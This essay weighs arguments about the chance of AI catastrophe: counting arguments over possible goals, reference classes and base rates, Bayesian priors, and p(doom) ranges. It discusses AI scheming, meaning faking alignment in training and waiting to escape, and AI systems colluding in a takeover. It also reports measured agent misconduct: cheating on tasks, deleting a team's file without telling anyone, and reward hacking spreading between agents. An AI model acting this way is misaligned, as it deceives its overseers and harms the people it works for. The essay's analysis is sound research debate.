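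If AI belongs with the new programs, doubting one's own model gives little reason to expect a better outcome. The post illustrates this with a forecaster whose model gives a 99% chance of doom. She admits that the model is almost certainly wrong, but she thinks that most surprises would make things worse and that only particular ones would help, such as regulation that delays AGI by ten years. She therefore lowers her estimate only to 90%.

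This is the argument from model error again, with a high fallback probability instead of 50%. A reader asked how anyone could know that failure is the default without already having a model of AI, and the post's author agreed that nobody could. That seems right, and it means that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting failure. Security engineers expect holes in software they don't understand because people have found holes in so much other software. They also know that somebody is looking for the holes. Whether a superintelligence would be that kind of adversary is part of the dispute.

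Even if an AI's goals probably won't match ours, it would still have to defeat us to cause a catastrophe. Kraus notes that companies could guard their systems better, that cheap AI models could watch the powerful ones for signs of malice, and that billions of other capable AI systems might exist by then and resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those systems might collude with one another and leave people out. Counting possible goals can't settle this disagreement, which is about what AI would be able to do.

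### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

To make a counting argument is to infer that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out two such arguments about scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An AI schemes if it pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later.

A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants to make paperclips or to prove theorems, it has the same reason to behave well for now: bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. So training would reward both. An AI that isn't scheming gets high reward only if its goals happen to fit the tasks. From this Carlsmith builds what he calls the strict counting argument:

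1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer and still get high reward, assuming that scheming would help it reach its goals.
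2. So, without some further account of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

He admits that this is "not especially principled". The argument leaves open what counts as a "way" and how much weight is substantial. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for AI systems that have goals and understand their situation. He reaches this estimate by balancing two impressions. Goals that would lead to scheming seem very common among possible goals, but "this AI is doing well in training because it wants power later" seems like a rather specific story to tell about any actual system.

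Carlsmith's counting argument, one of the most careful, leads him to a moderate probability of scheming, and scheming needn't end in catastrophe. To get from there to a 99% probability of catastrophe, one would have to trust the count much more than he does.

### Why the same reasoning predicts that neural networks fail

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think that even 25% is far too high. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they apply the same reasoning to a question with a known answer: do neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, learn anything beyond the examples in their training data? A network overfits when it gets the training examples right but fails on new ones. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitting network can give any answers to the new examples. By the strict argument, training should nearly always produce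 a network that overfits.

They work through a case from Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function that assigns one of these sums to every pair can therefore take

19,999^(10⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10^430,100,828

different forms. The training set had only 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those leaves

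19,999^(10⁸ − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions that fit the training data perfectly. One of them is addition. A function drawn at random from the rest would get each new problem right with a probability of 1 in 19,999, so it would solve about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems. The share of functions that get more than half of them right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. But the trained networks did generalise to problems they had not seen.

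Belrose and Pope use a separate experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks got nearly everything right on the training data, but their accuracy on new examples was below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same task, even though many of the bad networks had parameters similar to those of the normally trained networks.

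Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, and that counting arguments of this kind are unsound. They say the hazy argument fails too, because one could equally say there are "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the parody makes a basic mathematical mistake by counting functions instead of the possible settings of a network's memory. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay gives the example of a network with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. Suppose that a table of all the training answers takes up half of this. The other 4 million bits can take any values, which gives 2^4,000,000 networks that memorise the answers. A general rule for addition is much shorter. If it takes up 8,000 bits (a figure chosen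 here for illustration), 7,992,000 bits are free, which gives 2^7,992,000 networks. In this example, nearly all settings of the memory therefore generalise, even though nearly all functions overfit.

So the success of neural networks refutes only counting functions and treating them as equally likely, not counting in general. But this defense of counting is weakened by its reliance on evidence about how networks behave to choose between the two counts. Before that evidence existed, many researchers chose wrongly and expected large networks to overfit.

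The better count also doesn't show which goals an AI would have, though it suggests that training favours whatever takes few bits to specify. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on the LessWrong copy that this is a reason to worry. "The goal is" takes fewer bits than "the goal is helpfulness", he says, and if nothing specifies the rest, it will be whatever happens to be in memory. Belrose and Pope answer that scheming is complicated, because a schemer must behave well until it notices subtle signs that it could escape, and then behave quite differently. Carlsmith partly agrees, because he thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more than the simpler goals it allows. None of them measured these quantities in a superintelligence. They now disagree about how training works, and an appeal to ignorance can't settle that question.

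### Whether goals explain behaviour

One could try to save the strict argument by restricting the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that we apply it only to the variables that explain the others, and work out the probabilities of the others from those. If a machine in the square-plate factory sets the side length, and the length determines the area, we should spread our initial credence evenly over lengths and not over areas, which removes the contradiction.

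Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it. If an AI had a slot that held its goal and a separate engine that worked out how to achieve whatever goal was in the slot, the goal would explain the AI's behaviour. Huemer's rule would then allow counting over goals and forbid counting over behaviours. The parody about overfitting counts behaviours, namely the answers to addition problems, so it would fail while the argument about scheming survived.

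Belrose and Pope call this picture goal realism and argue for the opposite, goal reductionism. On their account, an AI learns a large collection of habits that different situations set off, and "its goal" is people's summary of the resulting behaviour. One reason they give is that a separate slot for the goal would be wasteful, because the engine would have to keep information that is useful only for goals the system doesn't have. They also argue that even knowing a system's explicit internal target may not help much in predicting what it does. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the room and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the part that scores the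 plans learned from ordinary medical records, and there is no reason to expect it to score such a plan especially well.

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals clearly explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and can see that the flight will get him there. If AI systems come to plan as people do, their goals will explain their behaviour in the same way. He adds that if AI has goals only in a thinner sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. Matthew Barnett, who also thinks counting arguments are weak, argues in the discussion below the essay that companies will deliberately build systems with goals because such systems are useful.

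I doubt that this dispute can carry as much as either side puts on it.

If goals are basic and Huemer is right, someone counting goals still has to decide what makes two goals different and whether simple goals deserve more credence than complicated ones. Huemer's rule doesn't settle either question. If goals are only summaries, a summary such as "it is trying to win at chess" still predicts moves in positions nobody has seen before, and a bad habit can do as much harm as a bad goal. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which habits will dominate in situations unlike the training data, and these are the situations that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

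### How much weight a count deserves

Carlsmith's main reply is that a prediction can be reasonable and still turn out false. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks we should give a "hefty" credence to his having gone to a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that Bob spent an earlier free day playing golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that we should change our minds much about the restaurant. Similarly, he says, a hefty credence in overfitting would have been reasonable before we had evidence about training, and the failure of that prediction doesn't show that a hefty credence in scheming is unreasonable now.

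A small calculation helps to show how far this goes. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Bob picks places at random from the full list and that he picks by taste, with each of the three kinds equally likely. Her credence in a Chinese restaurant is

0.5 × 1000/1101 + 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 62%.

The chance of golf was about 9% if Bob picks at random and 33% if he picks by taste. Hearing about the golf should lower her credence that he picks at random from 50% to about 21%, assuming he chooses restaurants and pastimes in the same way. Her credence in a Chinese restaurant then falls to about 46%. That is still substantial, so Carlsmith has a point, but the golf is relevant evidence.

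The evidence on overfitting is much stronger than the evidence from one round of golf. If training picked functions at random, networks would almost never generalise, but they routinely do, so training almost certainly doesn't pick functions at random. How much this should lower a credence in scheming depends on how similar scheming is to overfitting. Carlsmith asks what property training favours that generalising networks have and schemers lack. A schemer also behaves consistently in one sense, since it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Belrose and Pope offer only a brief list of possible answers to Carlsmith's question.

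Carlsmith treats the count as a starting point for people who have no better evidence, and says he would happily give it less weight if evidence showed that training works against scheming. That position doesn't support an estimate of 99%. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% also needs evidence of its own, because refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it without giving a reason to expect its absence. Barnett thinks it is too early for such confidence, and points out that training could mistakenly reward dishonest systems over honest ones, whatever the proportions among possible goals. Another commenter adds that networks generalise today partly because researchers spent years learning how to prevent overfitting. The first AI systems capable of scheming may not benefit from similar work.

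Carlsmith also challenges his critics to explain why counting possibilities so often seems right. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, and we know nothing else, a credence of about 1 in 1,000 that a particular resident is guilty looks sensible. Part of the explanation must be that everyone agrees on how to count residents. Exactly one of them is guilty, so the thousand credences have to average 1 in 1,000. Nobody has a comparable list of the goals an AI might have.

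### Random chords and random minds

A 2026 essay on LessWrong illustrates this difficulty with Bertrand's puzzle about the random chord. In the puzzle, a triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. Someone then draws a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

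- Pick the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
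- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and "at random" doesn't specify which set to use. The essayist argues that "a random goal" is no better defined. An AI is enormously complicated, and describing it by its goal simplifies it, much as a flat map simplifies the globe. Some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and a small class of AI systems could likewise look large under one description and tiny under another.

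Commenters had a good answer to this. Bertrand's three methods disagree, but in another puzzle every sensible method might give a probability below one in a million, and then it wouldn't matter which was right. They think AI is such a case. One of them considered every possible setting of a gigantic network's parameters, and argued that only a tiny fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. Friendly ones would be common only if the method of counting had a lot of very specific information built into it.

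The essayist accepts that this is a more reasonable place to start, but answers with an example from biology. Of the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs. Most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet animals that smart usually have legs, because natural selection favours legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that similarly selects for minds that don't kill us, so the rarity of friendly minds among all possible minds is weak evidence about the minds that companies will make.

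Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. Gyges compares this to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have evolved. Evolution could make new proteins by modifying existing ones. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the eye are about 96% alike, so a small change to one can produce the other. AI developers also build on what they already have, including earlier AI systems and a vast amount of human writing.

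This refutes the idea that companies draw minds at random, but the commenters didn't really hold it. The commenter who wrote about the gigantic network illustrated his view with made-up figures. He put the chance that a random superintelligence is friendly at astronomically small, and the chance after training at perhaps 50%. On those figures, the answer depends almost entirely on training rather than on how many possible minds are friendly.

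However, biology supports the optimists less clearly than Gyges suggests. Selection reliably produces whatever helps in the environment where it operates. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and expect AI to do very well in training. They worry about what happens when the environment changes, as it did for people when supermarkets began to sell ice cream. Supporting that worry requires evidence about how far the effects of training carry over to new situations, but not a count of all possible minds.

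### Evidence that could replace counting

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game where it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right instead of learning to collect the coin. This is a simple example of the barn problem. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix it, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new data. Byrnes objects that the AI in this game was far too simple to scheme, so its success is weak evidence about systems that could.

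Larger systems also cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

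Cheating rates differ widely between systems that face the same tasks, which one wouldn't expect if the number of ways to cheat determined how AI behaves. The differences suggest that the details of training matter greatly, although the models also differ in size and design, and Gray Swan did not vary one factor at a time. The rates measure cheating on tasks, and there is no formula for converting them into a probability of catastrophe.

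An agent's cheating rate is also not fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of those agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

A low rate of misbehaviour does not show that a system has the right goals, because a competent schemer would also score well on a test it recognised. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that a helpful AI and one with stranger aims look alike in typical cases, so one has to examine unusual ones. Experiments that change a model's training and then look for effects on its other behaviour are more informative. In one that Anthropic published in August 2026, models that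 had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That result supports the pessimists' worry about how training generalises without relying on a count of possible minds.

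## The view that an unprecedented catastrophe should start from a low base rate

Some people think arguing about goals and training is the wrong way to approach the question. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case for this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He sees no point in arguing with predictions of a high risk of extinction from AI on their own terms, and recommends "radical agnosticism" instead.

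Cowen's evidence comes from the history of technology. Nobody had any real idea at the start what printing or fossil fuels would bring. Printing helped produce the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. An early critic of fire could have warned that everything would burn, yet it was still good that people used it. Cowen concludes that every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, and that extinction is "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

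He also explains why clever people talk themselves into pessimism. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everything is destroyed takes one step, while one in which a whole society adapts and prospers takes hundreds. Someone who imagines the future from scratch will find the first kind much easier to complete, and will grow gloomier the longer she goes on.

Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it. He opposes slowing AI down, partly because he thinks the calm that most living Americans grew up with is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are. But that is an argument about what to do, and someone could accept it whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 40%.

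The forum post *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* adds that the base rate of human extinction is zero, with the caveat that the past is only a limited guide. Humanity has survived everything it has invented, detailed forecasts about radical technologies have a poor record, and frightening stories are easy to make up. Together these points make a respectable case that a person who hears a new story of catastrophe should start from a very low probability and ask for a lot of evidence before raising it.

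### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, takes its name from an argument he thinks Cowen is making: nobody can predict anything about AI, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander says he had trouble finding a stronger version, and tries three:

- Low base rate: things hardly ever kill humanity, and an uncertain situation offers no strong argument for moving away from that rate.
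- Many scenarios: extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possibilities, so its probability is about 1%.
- No proof: until somebody proves that a danger is real, its probability is zero.

He tests them by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship is harmless. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium for their reactor, or they might have died long ago. By inventing enough such possibilities, someone could get the probability that the aliens kill us below 0.5%, which is absurd.

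The argument from many scenarios also fails because we can't infer how many scenarios end in catastrophe from the fact that each one is improbable. Suppose there are a thousand detailed futures with a probability of 0.1% each, and 300 of them end in catastrophe. Cowen is right that each one is a distant possibility, but the probability of catastrophe is still 30%.

Alexander answers the demand for proof by recalling the doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had studied the matter yet, and the virus turned out to spread easily. Cowen, though, may want proof in order to justify restricting freedom. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023) reproduces a description of his interview with Roberts, which says that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain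 risk. It can be reasonable to demand strong evidence before restricting people's freedom, as a court does before sending someone to prison, but a jury can acquit a defendant without thinking the chance of guilt is low.

Alexander's list leaves out Cowen's remark about how easy it is to tell stories of destruction, which I think is the best part of Cowen's essay. Suppose a persuasive argument for catastrophe would turn up 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing such an argument should multiply the odds by only 1.5. Someone who began at 1% would go to about 1.5%, and someone who began at 50% would go to 60%. If Cowen is right about the stories, people who hear one should stay close to their starting estimates. This weakens the case for high estimates that rest on a story, but it isn't a reason to start with a low estimate.

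Alexander objects to starting from a low base rate. He argues that we have no base rate for alien starships or for AI systems more intelligent than people, because neither has ever arrived.

### Inventions and hominids

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their frequencies to guide its probability. The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many such classes, which usually have different frequencies. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) uses John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, as an example. The share of people who live to 61 differs among Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and consumptives. The philosopher Alan Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. We can state the probability that Smith reaches 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty, without supposing that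 he also has a probability independent of any description.

Alexander shows how much the base rate for AI catastrophe depends on the reference class. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which gives a rate of about 0%. But an intelligent species has also given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, beginning with *Australopithecus* and *Homo habilis*, and he says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a rate of about 100%. Readers of LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and say people should avoid it because neither side can win.

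The hominid reference class is less alarming than it first appears. Zach Freitas-Groff, who collected reference classes for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), wrote in its forum discussion that he had looked into this one and found that perhaps one of about 18 *Homo* species died out because of *Homo sapiens*, most likely the Neanderthals. According to the paper he found most useful, climate change caused most of the other extinctions, and some populations interbred with ours instead of dying off.

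One in 18 is about 6%, far below 100%. However, several of the 18 species, such as *Homo habilis*, disappeared long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so we couldn't have killed them. If only six overlapped with us, the rate is one in six, or about 17%. The choice between these figures depends on what counts as a case and what counts as extinction, which can't be settled from the fossils.

Statisticians and philosophers have proposed ways of choosing between classes. A blog post from the University of Kent describes a 2009 proposal by E. K. Cheng that courts should use a standard statistical criterion for comparing models. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities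 as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that there is a real problem. Different methods work well on different sets of cases, so one should pick a method that promises to be calibrated on the cases one cares about. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about a tenth of the events she calls 10% likely happen.)

This is good advice for a life insurer, who finds out every year how many customers have died and can replace an inaccurate mortality table. It is hard to follow for AI catastrophe because nobody has a few hundred comparable cases on which to test the invention class and the hominid class. Past calibration is also a good guide only if the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, which is the point in dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*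 that AI catastrophe has no reference class.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff thinks this gives up on reference classes too early. Some classes are more plausible than others, and even if nobody can choose one, the range of base rates they give may show which estimates are reasonable. It at least shows which class an extreme estimate depends on.

For each class he estimated how often extinction, or something he could use in its place, occurred over ten years, over fifty years and per event. He then took weighted averages. The newly capable species got the most weight, followed by known threats such as asteroids, because he found the other classes much less informative. These are his fifty-year figures for human extinction:

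| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier technologies | Threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
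| AI systems to date | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes, weighted | – | – | 3.75% | 0.03% |

His summary is a prior for extinction by 2070 of anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

The two averages in the last row differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The largest estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean averages the estimates' orders of magnitude. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. So someone could accept every number Freitas-Groff collected, and all his weights, and still not know whether to start at one in 27 or one in 3,000.

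Some of the figures deserve little trust. The geometric mean for AI systems to date is higher than the top of its range, so there must be a mistake. He warns that the extrapolation from AI incidents to eight billion deaths fits the data badly, and he calls the whole exercise rough.

In the species class, the rate depends heavily on which species count as newly intelligent. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans reached them. If only humans count, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows they haven't driven anything to extinction. Dividing by the eight great ape species lowers the rate to 6.25%, and dividing by some 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11%.

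We can learn more from the differences within the class. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this to the worry that AI might become powerful very quickly. The pattern suggests that a slow arrival is safer, perhaps because the animals that lived alongside early humans had time to adapt. This could matter for AI whichever base rate one prefers.

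Freitas-Groff concludes that there is a lot of room to argue over which reference class to use. Probabilities in the single digits or low double digits fit the historical classes well, but only the fate of the megafauna supports anything much higher. Current forecasts are similar. Growiec and Prettner report that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a probability of 5%, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Freitas-Groff's own final probabilities were higher than his priors.

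These numbers cover extinction only. He also estimated that AI would come to control 5–60% of the resources now available to humans, with means of roughly 16% and 26%. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two sets of figures. A low starting point for extinction is therefore compatible with a moderate one for catastrophe. The share of resources isn't itself a probability of catastrophe, though, because AI could manage most of the economy while people decide what it does.

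### What a clean record can show

The row for earlier technologies comes closest to Cowen's argument, and it is simple enough to work through. Suppose each threatening invention has the same unknown chance of killing everyone. We need a prior for that chance, and statisticians often use a family of curves called Beta distributions for this. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives the first invention a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of causing extinction. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the probability for the next one is

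*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1) and gives 1/(*n* + 2). Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). The last row below adds a prior that starts at 1%.

| Prior | No inventions yet | After 7 harmless ones | After 100 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 11% | 1% |
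| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.125% | 0.01% |

The number of inventions also depends on how they are counted. Freitas-Groff picked from a list the inventions for which he could tell a story about how they could cause extinction. His lowest figure, 0.61%, implies about 81 of them. Grouping similar inventions into categories leaves about nine, which gives 5%. For his highest figure, 6.33%, he estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call an extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which implies about seven. He thinks all three results are too high, because they start at 50% and ignore the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

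We can assess the record without a prior by calculating how likely it would be at different rates. If each invention had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving a hundred would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. At a rate of 4.5%, it would be 1%. Surviving a hundred inventions is therefore strong evidence against a high rate, but it hardly helps to distinguish between low rates. The chance of a clean record is 37% if the rate is 1% and 99% if the rate is 0.01%, which favours the lower rate by a factor of only 2.7. With seven inventions, even a rate of 48% would leave a 1% chance of a clean record.

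A long record of inventions that caused no catastrophe can therefore lower someone's probability from 50% to around 1%, provided that AI belongs in the same class as those inventions. Reaching one in ten thousand requires a prior that was already low.

The record may also be weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests, for a reason Freitas-Groff raises about natural risks. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count inventions, so people will always find a record with no extinctions, whatever the true rate. But if inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some of them to have killed half of humanity, leaving survivors to record it. No invention has done that, which is some evidence that the rate is low.

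The class remains the weakest point. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI is like earlier inventions, with a rate of 0.5%, and gives the other 10% to the idea that it is like the arrival of humans among the megafauna, with a rate of 50%. Her probability of extinction is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.5%.

To keep her estimate below 1%, she can give the megafauna comparison a credence of only about 1%. If she prefers the 6% rate from the hominids, she can give that comparison about 9%. A very low estimate thus requires a lot of confidence that AI is an ordinary invention. Cowen can hardly claim that confidence, because someone who thinks that nobody can foresee what AI will do has little basis for being 99% sure that it will turn out like the printing press.

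### Whether the probability could be far below 1%

A defender of very low estimates might refuse to give the alarming comparison even 1%. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, which used tossed coins to argue against a universal minimum, gives a second example, from mathematics. Suppose pairs of points in a large set are joined at random. A route that visits every point exactly once almost certainly doesn't exist when there are few links, but almost certainly does once the number of links passes a threshold. The probability is moderate only in a narrow band around that threshold, and the essayist thinks large systems often behave like this.

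The mathematics is right, but it doesn't support a low credence. If someone doesn't know how many links there are, and thinks the number is equally likely to be well above the threshold or well below it, her credence that a route exists should be about 50%. This is so even though she knows that the number of links almost certainly settles whether there is a route. If AI is such a system, we would still need to know which side of the threshold it is on.

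The essayist turns to economic history for that. Past scientific and industrial revolutions began with a burst of innovation and then slowed, and none came close to producing a superintelligence before returns diminished. This evidence is relevant, but it mostly concerns whether anyone will build a superintelligence. Using it also assumes that AI belongs in the same class as steam engines and electricity.

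Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected to the whole approach. According to the essayist, Nanda argued that a person thinking about a large system is still a small system herself, so the chance of a mistake in her reasoning doesn't shrink as the number of coins grows. Nanda said he was a fairly firm atheist but wouldn't put the chance of changing his mind after long thought as low as 10⁻²⁰. The essayist replied that evidence can accumulate too, and that critics should produce contrary evidence or point to a definite flaw before asking anyone to abandon a well-supported estimate.

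That reply works for a coin that somebody has tested thousands of times, but the possibility of a mistake matters much more for a superintelligent AI, which nobody has tested.

One reader of the essay defended a low estimate without relying on a universal minimum probability. He considered particular routes to disaster, such as an AI trained towards the wrong goal or a person deliberately building something destructive, gave each a small probability and added them up. He then wondered whether he had good reasons for those small probabilities or was just reluctant to write down zero.

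## The view that ignorance calls for a range instead of a single number

Someone who can't choose between Freitas-Groff's reference classes might reasonably report the whole range of probabilities those classes give. Forecasters often publish ranges, but a range such as "10–90%" can mean several things, and only one of them matches the state of mind that defenders of the range view recommend.

### What a published range can mean

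A range can stand for any of these:

- Disagreement: several people each hold a single number, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest.
- Uncertainty about models: one person considers several models of how AI will develop, which imply different probabilities, and gives each model a weight. She still has a single probability, because she can average the models' answers by weight.
- Imprecise credence: one person's opinion doesn't settle on any number within the range, even after reflection.
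- Reticence: the person doesn't want to be pinned down. She may have a number in mind, or may never have tried to find one.

One way to tell these kinds of range apart is to ask whether the event is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn. Suppose the range is 10–90%, and 40 of the urn's 100 balls are red. A forecaster with weighted models can work out the answer, and the members of a group will disagree. A forecaster with an imprecise credence will have no opinion, however long she thinks about it.

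Jan Leike gave 10–90% as his p(doom) in July 2023, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer, he explained why his team had set itself four years to solve alignment, saying that he had a lot of uncertainty about the future and that "nobody really knows" how it will go. But he also thought his team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". That doesn't determine his p(doom), since he also listed dangers that would remain after a technical success, including misuse, other developers' unaligned systems, and companies that pursue profit at everyone else's expense. Still, someone who thinks the main technical problem will probably be solved has more of an opinion than "10–90%" conveys. The most likely explanation seems to be that he was reluctant to give a narrower estimate. Karnofsky used the same endpoints for a different purpose,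 to mark which of other people's estimates he could take seriously.

In a 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation "somewhere between" 10% and 25%. That range combined the risk of a model malfunctioning with the risk of people or states misusing one. By September 2025 he was giving a single figure of 25%. He was more probably rounding on both occasions than expressing an imprecise credence in 2023. Narrowing an imprecise credence to 25% would have required new evidence that ruled out everything except the upper end of the range.

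The third range is about when advanced AI will arrive, though readers could easily take it as a probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for its scenario "AI 2027". In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The post has six authors, and the sentence before the range reports what "all of us" forecast, so the range probably covers their separate answers. At least one of them holds a very exact number. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader asks Daniel Kokotajlo why he lowered his probability of the same event by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%, a change that nobody with an imprecise credence would make.

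The group is also uncertain about models. In its previous forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each author weighted three forecasting methods, and the group's computer model combined them. The November post uses more methods to predict when AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff. One method extends the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates from researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. The group's main model, adjusted to fit the latest evidence, gives a median of February 2027.

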